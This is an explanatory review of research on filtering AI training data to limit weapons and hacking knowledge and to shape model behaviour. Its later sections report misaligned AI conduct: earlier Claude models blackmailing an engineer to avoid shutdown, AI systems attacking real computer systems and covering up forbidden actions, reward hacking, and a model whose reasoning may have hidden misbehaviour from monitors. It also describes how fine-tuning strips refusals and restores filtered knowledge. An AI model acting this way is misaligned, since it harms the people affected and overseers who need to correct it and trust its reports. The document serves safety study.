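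Token classifiers can learn from poor labels, which is more encouraging for the first premise. Rathi and Radford had a weak classifier label the training text for a stronger one. The stronger token classifier outperformed the weak one that labelled its data, but the document classifier did not. They also found that labels for whole documents were almost as useful for training a token classifier as labels for single tokens. That would help with weapons research, where few people are qualified to label the text and even fewer would want to label it word by word.

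### Whether released Claude models are filtered this way

These experiments used models that Anthropic never released, and the company has published much less about Claude's training data. Around the time of the first experiment, a researcher told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could easily afford this kind of filtering, "and who knows if they do it" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

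Anthropic writes in its February 2026 Risk Report that the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.6 were "somewhat hampered by our deliberate removal of some training data", and that it did this to reduce dangerous capabilities. It adds that a sophisticated attacker with access to the model's parameters could plausibly undo this by fine-tuning. EleutherAI tested this risk on its own filtered models.

So Anthropic did remove data for safety from the training set of at least one released model. But its statement is a short note below a table of test results on novel chemical and biological weapons, and it does not specify what Anthropic removed, how much, with what classifier, or whether it filtered documents or tokens. Anthropic published no comparison with an unfiltered Opus 4.6, so readers cannot tell how large an effect "somewhat hampered" describes. There is no public confirmation that Anthropic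 used the filter from the August 2025 experiment or the token-level method for any released Claude model.

The same report lists Anthropic's safeguards against help with known chemical and biological weapons. They include classifiers that screen conversations, vetting of users who want exemptions, payments to people who find jailbreaks, and protection of the model's parameters. Data filtering is not on the list, although Anthropic redacted one entry.

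Descriptions published with individual models are no more informative. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) mentions only "deduplication and classification" for the 5.5 models. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which predates the experiment, used the same phrase.

Whatever Anthropic removed, its models still have a great deal of knowledge relevant to weapons. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on a virology test, compared with 22.1% for human experts. Anthropic puts even Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the 5.5 models, in the same risk category as Sonnet 5.5 for help with known chemical and biological weapons. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards.

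Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X in 2026 why the company does not rely on filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that removing only text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect, and that removing enough to make a real difference would probably take out so much biology and chemistry that the models would be far less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Wei gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the attempts were. His first point is consistent with the fall of 2.9 points. It also does not contradict the Risk Report, since a company can remove some data and still rely on other safeguards.

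His concern about usefulness would be less serious if a developer could give different users different models. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered version and vetted scientists a complete one. Training two frontier models from scratch would be very expensive, but they found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could add the missing subjects later at a reasonable cost.

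Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, an alternative to filtering developed with the research company AE Studio. The post calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed abilities. With GRAM, a dedicated group of neurons learns from text about a sensitive subject, such as virology, while the rest of the network stays frozen. The developer can later delete that group or keep it. With four sensitive subjects, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model.

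In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group removed the knowledge about as well as filtering the data would have. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general science for either method to separate. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

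## Deep Ignorance and gpt-oss: filtering in models anyone can modify

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen conversations and cut off people who misuse it. Once it publishes the model's parameters, it can do neither, and it cannot recall the copies. The refusals it trained into the model offer little protection either, because an attacker can remove them. When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers found that some further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without making the model worse at general tests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

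If the developer kept hazardous knowledge out of the model, an attacker who removes its refusals also has to put the knowledge back, which takes suitable text and computing power. The third premise of the filtering argument is that no attacker can do this without substantial resources.

### A keyword list and a classifier

To test filtering as a defence, EleutherAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to train several language models from scratch, with and without hazardous biology in the data. They used a stand-in for the real hazard: facts about subjects such as dual-use virology, which are fairly harmless in themselves but related to making biological weapons. The filter had two stages:

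1. A program searched each document for about 6,000 terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the corpus, passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier examined the other 8% and removed documents that scored above a threshold.

Searching for words takes very little computing power, and the classifier had to process only one document in twelve. Running it took 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

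The keyword list did most of the filtering. For the first 500 billion tokens of its two main filtered models, EleutherAI skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged. For the final 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised text, it used both the list and the classifier for one model and the list alone for the other. EleutherAI chose to err on the side of removing too much, and the list's precision must have been very low, since hardly any of the removed 8% can have been about biological weapons.

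### Scores near chance

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. The unfiltered one scored about 50% on the biology questions in WMDP, but EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Scores on this test may therefore partly reflect test-taking skill rather than knowledge, which is also a reason for caution about the Apertus models' 51–57% on WMDP.

EleutherAI therefore made two harder versions. The first kept only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. The second had 1,076 questions, and the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored clearly below the unfiltered model on the first version, though still above chance, and about as well as guessing on the second.

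Filtering hardly reduced general knowledge. The model that used both filtering stages at the end of training showed no notable loss, and the one filtered by keywords throughout did slightly worse on MMLU. EleutherAI concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That may be right for a developer with spare text. These models trained on a small part of the available web, so the researchers could replace what they removed, but a frontier developer might find that harder.

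This effect is much larger than that of Anthropic's filter, and it is much better evidence for the second premise, that filtering keeps a model from gaining the ability. But the experiment shares a weakness with Anthropic's. The keyword list, much of the classifier's training data and the test questions all came from the same collection of papers, so the filter suited the test unusually well.

### 300 million tokens of further training

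The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on those papers. The attack used 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps, each a small update to the model's parameters. The filtered models' scores rose but were still noticeably below the unfiltered model's when the attack ended.

EleutherAI also took an unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Before any attack, this worked about as well as filtering. Under attack, the model's score soon returned to its level before circuit breaking. Other safeguards added after pretraining have generally failed within a few hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

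Circuit breaking also failed after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Most people who fine-tune open-weight models have innocent reasons, but they could still remove such a safeguard by accident.

EleutherAI concedes that 300 million tokens is not very much. An attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing EleutherAI's filter would take less than $100 of computing time, given suitable data. This claim is slightly too strong, because they price one attack at about $50, and EleutherAI's attack did not fully restore the lost knowledge. But even ten times as much training would cost about $500.

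EleutherAI expects data to be the main obstacle for an attacker. WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000, and text about real weapons would be harder to obtain than this harmless stand-in. The argument is reasonable, but the figure includes the cost of writing test questions, which an attacker does not need.

A bigger problem is that only one attacker has to restore the knowledge. That person can then post the altered model online, as people already do with "uncensored" versions of open-weight models that no longer refuse requests. The filter therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share the result.

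### Hazardous text in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous text that someone gives it. EleutherAI had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert who had not seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. The filtered models did little better than guess without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

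Circuit breaking works better here because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information came from. EleutherAI therefore proposes using both filtering to resist fine-tuning and circuit breaking to stop the model from using text in its prompt. Together, they also resisted prompts containing worked examples and direct interference with the model's internal activity better than either did alone.

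However, none of the models withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. This is a serious gap, since anyone able to fine-tune a model can also paste text into a prompt. The combined defence mainly helps against people who can paste text but can't fine-tune.

EleutherAI also tried to teach the models false biology by training them on papers rewritten to be full of errors. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false papers exposed the models to more of the subject's vocabulary, which helped them pick out likely answers.

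A filtered model's ability to use text supplied to it can be an advantage for a company that hosts its own model. The company could give vetted scientists the filtered model connected to a database of hazardous research, and give everyone else the same model without the database.

### OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss

The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as EleutherAI's models, but it uses only about 5 billion of them for each token. OpenAI reports in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o.

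The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) briefly describes those filters, which used OpenAI's moderation tool and safety classifiers to remove material including abuse images, hateful content, violence and CBRN information. OpenAI also wrote that most of its effective safety measures come after pretraining, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". That was sensible for GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts. But users of gpt-oss can train away the refusals and run the model without monitoring, so safety depends more on the filter.

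Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, simulating an attacker with OpenAI's training methods and a computing budget of more than $1 million. The released model scored zero on long-answer questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of 20%, but it remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The training made little difference in cybersecurity.

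OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, then one of its strongest hosted models. The fine-tuned model did worse on most of OpenAI's own biology tests and about equally well on tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it had not reached the "High" level of risk, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

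The conclusion was about gpt-oss as a whole, and it is little evidence that the filter worked. The model outscored experts on questions about biological threats, so it had some knowledge of the subject, although it could also search the web.

### Why OpenAI saw no effect from removing biology

OpenAI's one comparison that bears on filtering was between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted model that did about as well on general tests. For gpt-oss, besides applying the CBRN filter, OpenAI had cut the amount of text from several biology datasets roughly in half. It had not made that cut for o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to be better at biology once they had trained both models to stop refusing. It was not, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

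The two groups filtered their data differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with EleutherAI's. OpenAI halved the biology data, while EleutherAI tried to remove every document on one part of biology. Half of a large collection of biology papers still contains most of the important facts, because papers repeat one another. Rathi and Radford's finding that a few labelling errors greatly weaken a filter supports this explanation.

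The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the CBRN filter. The only difference in data that Wallace and colleagues mention is the halved datasets, and o4-mini may well have had the same filter, since OpenAI had already used it for GPT-4o. If so, comparing the two models could not show the filter's effect.

The two models also weren't a matched pair. They may have differed in size, data and training, and similar scores on general tests don't guarantee that they would otherwise have been equally good at biology. If gpt-oss would otherwise have been somewhat better, the halving could have removed that advantage without anyone noticing.

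The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. EleutherAI mostly asked for facts from research papers. Several of OpenAI's tests require a model to work out why an experiment failed. A model with strong general reasoning may be able to do this with less specialised knowledge. Measuring how much this matters would require giving both kinds of test to the same pair of models.

A more worrying explanation is that larger models fill in what the filter removed. Experiments so far suggest the opposite, since filtering had more effect on larger models in studies by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues. But the largest models in those studies had 1.8 billion and 3 billion parameters, and gpt-oss can reason at length before it answers, so this explanation remains possible.

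OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that halving the biology in a corpus achieves little, but weak evidence about strict filtering. Wallace and colleagues also draw the hopeful conclusion that if removing biology did little harm, an attacker may not gain much by adding more. That may hold for ordinary biology, but they acknowledge that training the model on the documents the CBRN filter removed might have improved it further. They did not try this, so their worst-case study left out the most direct attack on the filter.

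### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed data related to cybersecurity from the pretraining corpus of a much larger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and from the tasks used in its later training. The model has around 3 trillion parameters. In October 2026 Moonshot reported that it scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

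The model's failure rate thus doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. That is a real reduction in capability, but the model still knows a lot about hacking, since it completed about four in five tasks and did better than its predecessor. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its figures combine the effects of filtering the corpus and removing tasks from later training.

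Moonshot published the weights soon afterwards, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The 81.0% applies only to the model as Moonshot made it. Anyone with enough computing power can now train it further on the security research that Moonshot left out.

### Training a model to be bad at a subject

Filtering leaves the removed documents unused. Glarou and Jaggi, of the Swiss university EPFL, found a use for some of them. With their method, DETER, a model trains on the filtered corpus, but after every 50 steps it takes one step that makes it worse at predicting the removed text. In simplified form:

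Ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(kept text)

Suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(removed text)

Here θ is the model's parameters, and L is its loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, η is the step size, and c sets the strength of the suppression. The ordinary step subtracts the gradient to lower the loss, and the suppression step adds it to raise the loss.

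Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens of training it needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. "Unlearning" here means RMU, a method that is meant to remove knowledge from the filtered model after pretraining.

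| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | DETER | DETER relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The advantage grew with every increase in model size. However, Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression for the largest model to protect its general abilities, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. The largest DETER model still did somewhat worse than the filtered one on questions about biology and general knowledge.

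Even with the twentyfold increase, the largest model recovered after only 2.09 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of its pretraining text. EleutherAI's attack used almost 150 times as many tokens and still fell short, but the two results are based on different measures. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, which is probably easier to restore than the ability to answer exam questions. Multiplying EleutherAI's 300 million tokens by 20 therefore wouldn't show that DETER could withstand 6 billion.

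Glarou and Jaggi also tested the models on medical questions during a longer attack. As intended, the DETER model remained worse at medicine than the model with document filtering, but by the end it was no worse than the model with token filtering. The large advantage in the table may therefore overstate how long DETER would delay an attacker who wants useful answers.

### Protein and genome models

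Developers also filter the training data of specialised biological models. A protein language model learns from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Such predictions could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release these models with open weights.

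Developers of two prominent biological models have already used filtering as a safeguard. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi, out of the DNA model's training data. ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. They found that this made their protein model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and had little effect elsewhere. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. They could not tell how much of the lost ability they had restored because they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

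To make that comparison, Maiwald and colleagues trained their own filtered and unfiltered models, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, using the design of an earlier protein model, ESM-2. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins but performed about the same on other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models' predictions of mutation effects improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did for viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins.

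These averages combine very different results for different virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the model's mutation predictions had got worse. Those predictions hardly changed for the family that includes influenza, so a developer relying on the average could wrongly believe it had protected against influenza.

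Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins cost $47–79 in computing time and restored its ability to predict viral sequences. The data would also cost an attacker little, because most viral sequences are in public databases. EleutherAI's hope that scarce data will slow attackers down therefore doesn't apply here.

The computing power needed for recovery did rise steeply with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Their larger models also needed more tokens to recover. Glarou and Jaggi's figures for filtering alone show no such increase in tokens, so the evidence on whether recovery is harder in large models is mixed.

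Even fine-tuning on permitted data undid part of the filtering. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions about mutations in viral proteins closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind. But the result shows a limit of EleutherAI's test, which used Wikipedia text far removed from biology, because harmless fine-tuning in a closely related subject may undo more of the filtering.

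Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous viral data or to the models. Their results give some support to controlling the data, since models trained without data on a family of viruses did not become good at that family by learning about others. This would work best for sequences that nobody has published yet.

### Looking it up or working it out

The most common objection to filtering is that a capable model doesn't need to learn hazardous information in training if it can look it up or work it out later. This objection challenges the fourth premise and becomes stronger as models improve.

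Web search is a simpler way to give a model knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web and open pages, and anyone who downloads it can connect it to a search tool. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the model's improvement in biology after fine-tuning to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing requests.

EleutherAI replied in 2025 that a model with a search tool offers limited help, because a person could use the tool directly. This argument was more convincing when models mostly answered single questions. An agent that can read hundreds of papers and combine what it finds saves its user a lot of work, even if every paper is public. Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon doesn't show how much a filtered model with a search tool would help, because the Claude model in the trial was not ignorant of the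 subject.

A better reply is that searching also takes knowledge. EleutherAI's test always supplied the right abstract, without any misleading sources. On the real web, a model has to know what to look for and which of several conflicting sources to trust, and a filtered model should be worse at both. Some practical knowledge may also be missing from the web. These are good reasons to expect filtering to slow an attacker down, but the experiments above did not measure by how much. Measuring this would require a test in which a filtered and an unfiltered model both have to find the information themselves.

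It is harder to prevent a model from working out dangerous knowledge from first principles. Scientists invented every existing weapon without having read about it, so a capable enough model could in principle do so from ordinary chemistry and biology. Preventing this would require removing science broadly from the training data, which Anthropic's Jerry Wei warned against.

A reasonable answer for biology is that many of the important facts, such as which mutation lets a virus spread through the air, come from experiments and can't be worked out by reasoning alone. Wallace and colleagues similarly write that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge of the world rather than on reasoning. EleutherAI's models also kept most of their general biology knowledge but couldn't answer the hazardous questions. However, those models were small and answered immediately, and a model that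 can reason for hours might get further.

The answer is much weaker for cybersecurity. A model that understands code can read a program, guess where a flaw might be, and test the guess within seconds. It can learn by trial and error what a filter removed from its training data, without a laboratory or a hacking manual. This may partly explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 81%.

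## Filtering to change behaviour: text about AI and toxic text

Developers can also filter training data to change how a model behaves rather than what it knows. For example, they might remove stories about machines that turn on their makers, or abusive forum posts. The evidence that this improves behaviour is mixed. In the main experiment on text about AI, adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. In an experiment on toxic text, leaving some of it in the training data made models easier to correct.

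### Why text about AI might matter

When a developer prompts a pretrained model to act as an AI assistant, its behaviour depends partly on what it has learned about how AI systems act. Much of that comes from science fiction, news stories and safety research about AI that deceives people or resists being shut down. A model trained on a lot of such text may be more likely to act that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. (Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.)

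*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a further worry from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that the problem could become far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AI, because text about superhuman AI seems to be even more negative.

### Four models with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens:

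- The *unfiltered* model was the one EleutherAI had trained for *Deep Ignorance*, with a standard round of midtraining.
- The *filtered* model learned from text with most discussion of AI removed.
- The third model learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about misaligned AI.
- The fourth learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about aligned AI.

The filter was a list of terms meant to catch general discussion of AI and negative mentions of non-human intelligences, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents. Surely far less than 9.3% of the text is about AI, so the filter must have removed a lot of unrelated material, which could also have affected the model.

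The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text for the third and fourth models. They included news articles, research papers and plot summaries. Each described an AI system facing a high-stakes choice and explained why it chose one option over the other.

To score misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to new situations.

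The table gives scores before and after post-training. It includes three more models: one trained on filtered data plus documents about aligned AI, and two given synthetic documents only at the very end of pretraining.

| Training text | Matched questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
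| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Filtered, plus aligned AI | 4% | 4% | 7% | 6% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AI at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Before post-training, filtering lowered the score on matched questions by 14 points, while adding documents about aligned AI lowered it by 36.

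A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's starting score of 45% shows only a slight overall preference for the aligned actions. That model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position, which pushes a score towards 50% because the researchers presented the options in both orders. The fall to 9% is good evidence that the documents taught the model which action an AI assistant should choose, but much weaker evidence that ordinary web text had made the model inclined to betray people.

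Documents about misaligned AI had little effect when the researchers spread them throughout training. They raised the score by 6 points on matched questions and not at all on held-out ones. The better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment comes from the model trained on them at the end, which chose the misaligned action about seven times in ten, well above chance. Timing mattered more than quantity, since that model was trained on only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

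### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all the models the same way, on 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. For the "after" scores in the table, they told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

On matched questions, the benefit of filtering shrank from 14 points to 6. The benefit of adding documents about aligned AI shrank proportionally less, from 36 points to 25. Adding these documents only at the end worked about as well after post-training as using them throughout, so a developer could get most of the benefit at little expense. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that safety data helped in ordinary use when it was added at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through, so the best timing may depend on the kind of data.

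Surprisingly, the model given extra text about misaligned AI throughout training ended up better behaved than the filtered one, at 21% against 28%. The researchers suggest that post-training can target bad behaviour more easily if a model has been trained on many examples of it. This doesn't explain why the model given such text only at the end finished at 43%. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, so some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs.

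Better post-training might also achieve as much as the synthetic documents. The researchers' safety examples were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language, while their test was about deception and power-seeking. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size that was trained differently and without these documents, scored 8% on the same matched questions, slightly better than the 9% scored by the model trained on documents about aligned AI.

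Filtering reduced the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 48%. Adding documents about aligned AI lowered it by 2 to 4 points. The paper calls this drop minimal, but the model given these documents throughout training dropped 11 points on each of two tests, one of school science and one of everyday physical reasoning.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

Choosing the right option in a quiz is much easier than behaving well over a long task with tools and conflicting instructions. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that models with 6.9 billion parameters are too weak for realistic tests of such behaviour. Results in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggest that improvements on quizzes may not carry over to other settings. An AI model read post-training data and flagged examples likely to cause misalignment. Removing those examples improved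 most models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether it improved their open-ended conversations.

The synthetic documents also closely resembled the test. When Tice and colleagues instead used ordinary fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, it lowered the misalignment score far less. They suspect that the similarity between documents and questions may be the main reason. The low score on held-out questions is some reassurance, but those questions had the same format as the others and covered the same kinds of risk.

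On personality tests, training on documents about aligned AI reduced signs of Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly affected traits such as openness and extraversion. The filtered model showed more of the dark traits than the unfiltered one. Its answers were also closer to random, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. Its lower misalignment score therefore may not reflect a generally better character.

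### The case for keeping discussion of AI

The researchers do not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. A model that knew little about misalignment would be worse at helping with safety research and at advising policymakers and the public about the risks of advanced AI.

Ignorance could also make a model's own behaviour worse. The text that such a filter removes contains most of what people think about which AI actions are good or bad. For example, a model might discover reward hacking during later training, meaning that it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. If it had never read about reward hacking, it might be less able to recognise the problem and correct itself.

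*Alignment midtraining for animals* summarises an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which training had led a model to misbehave broadly. Documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour eliminated the wider misbehaviour, which suggests that what a model has read about an action affects what it learns from taking that action. But this doesn't clearly favour keeping the text, because filtering might remove the harmful association too.

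Narrower filtering is easier to defend. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may still want to remove detailed descriptions of how people monitor a model's written reasoning, because these could help a model infer when it is being watched. This is more like removing hazardous knowledge than trying to improve a model's character.

### Anthropic's documents and stories

Anthropic has tested added documents on much more capable models. In one of its fictional test scenarios, an AI agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on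 what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

The researchers trained models further on stories about AI behaving admirably and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. None of the stories targeted blackmail. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on smaller models, the improvement from constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

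This is better evidence about behaviour than the multiple-choice study, because the models had to decide what to do with the tools and information they were given. The results for fiction were also more favourable. This may be because Claude models are better at applying a story's lesson to other situations, or because many of Anthropic's stories spelled out the character's reasoning, whereas Tice and colleagues thought their own fiction spent too many words on plot and scenery. The result suggests that a developer can counteract bad examples without removing them, but Anthropic added all this text after pretraining and did not compare it with filtering.

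Kutasov and colleagues also trained directly on scenarios much like the test. About 10,000 examples of the model resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A different dataset, in which Claude advised *users* facing ethical dilemmas, matched the best results with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. It also did better on a broader automated assessment, where training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misalignment. Training on text that closely matches a test can therefore improve the score without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere, which is also the main worry about the 9% in the multiple-choice study.

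Anthropic has applied its new methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since a method can generalise from stories to a blackmail test and still fail in untested situations. But Lindsey's remark is a good reason not to treat the fall to 19% as a general measure of safety.

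An outside study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), was similarly cautious. Researchers at Arcadia Impact and Resolution tested models with up to 110 billion parameters on up to 1 billion tokens of documents about alignment. When later training examples fitted two possible motives, the documents could steer a model towards one of them, but the researchers showed this only in simple cases. Models did not robustly learn rules from descriptions alone, and also needed demonstrations of the behaviour at some stage. The researchers concluded that there is too little public evidence to say confidently that this approach can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

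### OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment partly to the composition of its pretraining data. This suggests that at least one large developer now uses pretraining data to influence behaviour. But "composition" could mean removing text about misaligned AI, adding text about aligned AI, or something else. OpenAI reports no measured effect of the change in the overview or in the system card's single sentence on training data.

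Besides data and grading, undetected misbehaviour could partly explain why serious misbehaviour flags halved between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so the system that raised the flags may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour if it relied partly on that reasoning. OpenAI's other tests found Astra better at respecting security boundaries, so missed cases are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

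### Toxic text

Developers were filtering out insults, slurs and threats long before they worried about text on AI, because a model trained on abuse may produce abuse. But in 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising it and at answering questions in most of the subjects tested.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether filtering still pays once a developer corrects the model afterwards. Their argument starts from how models represent concepts. A model stores many concepts as directions in its internal activity, and it has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so some directions overlap. The researchers define a concept's *entanglement* as its greatest overlap with any other:

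Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j

Here each v is a direction of length 1, so E ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on little toxic text will represent toxicity in a direction that overlaps heavily with harmless concepts. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then also damage those concepts.

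To test this on real text, the researchers trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned web dataset, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They then steered each model by shifting its activity away from the toxic direction as it wrote.

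The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts, which gave the best results under steering. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise shows damage from steering.

| Training text and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
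| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
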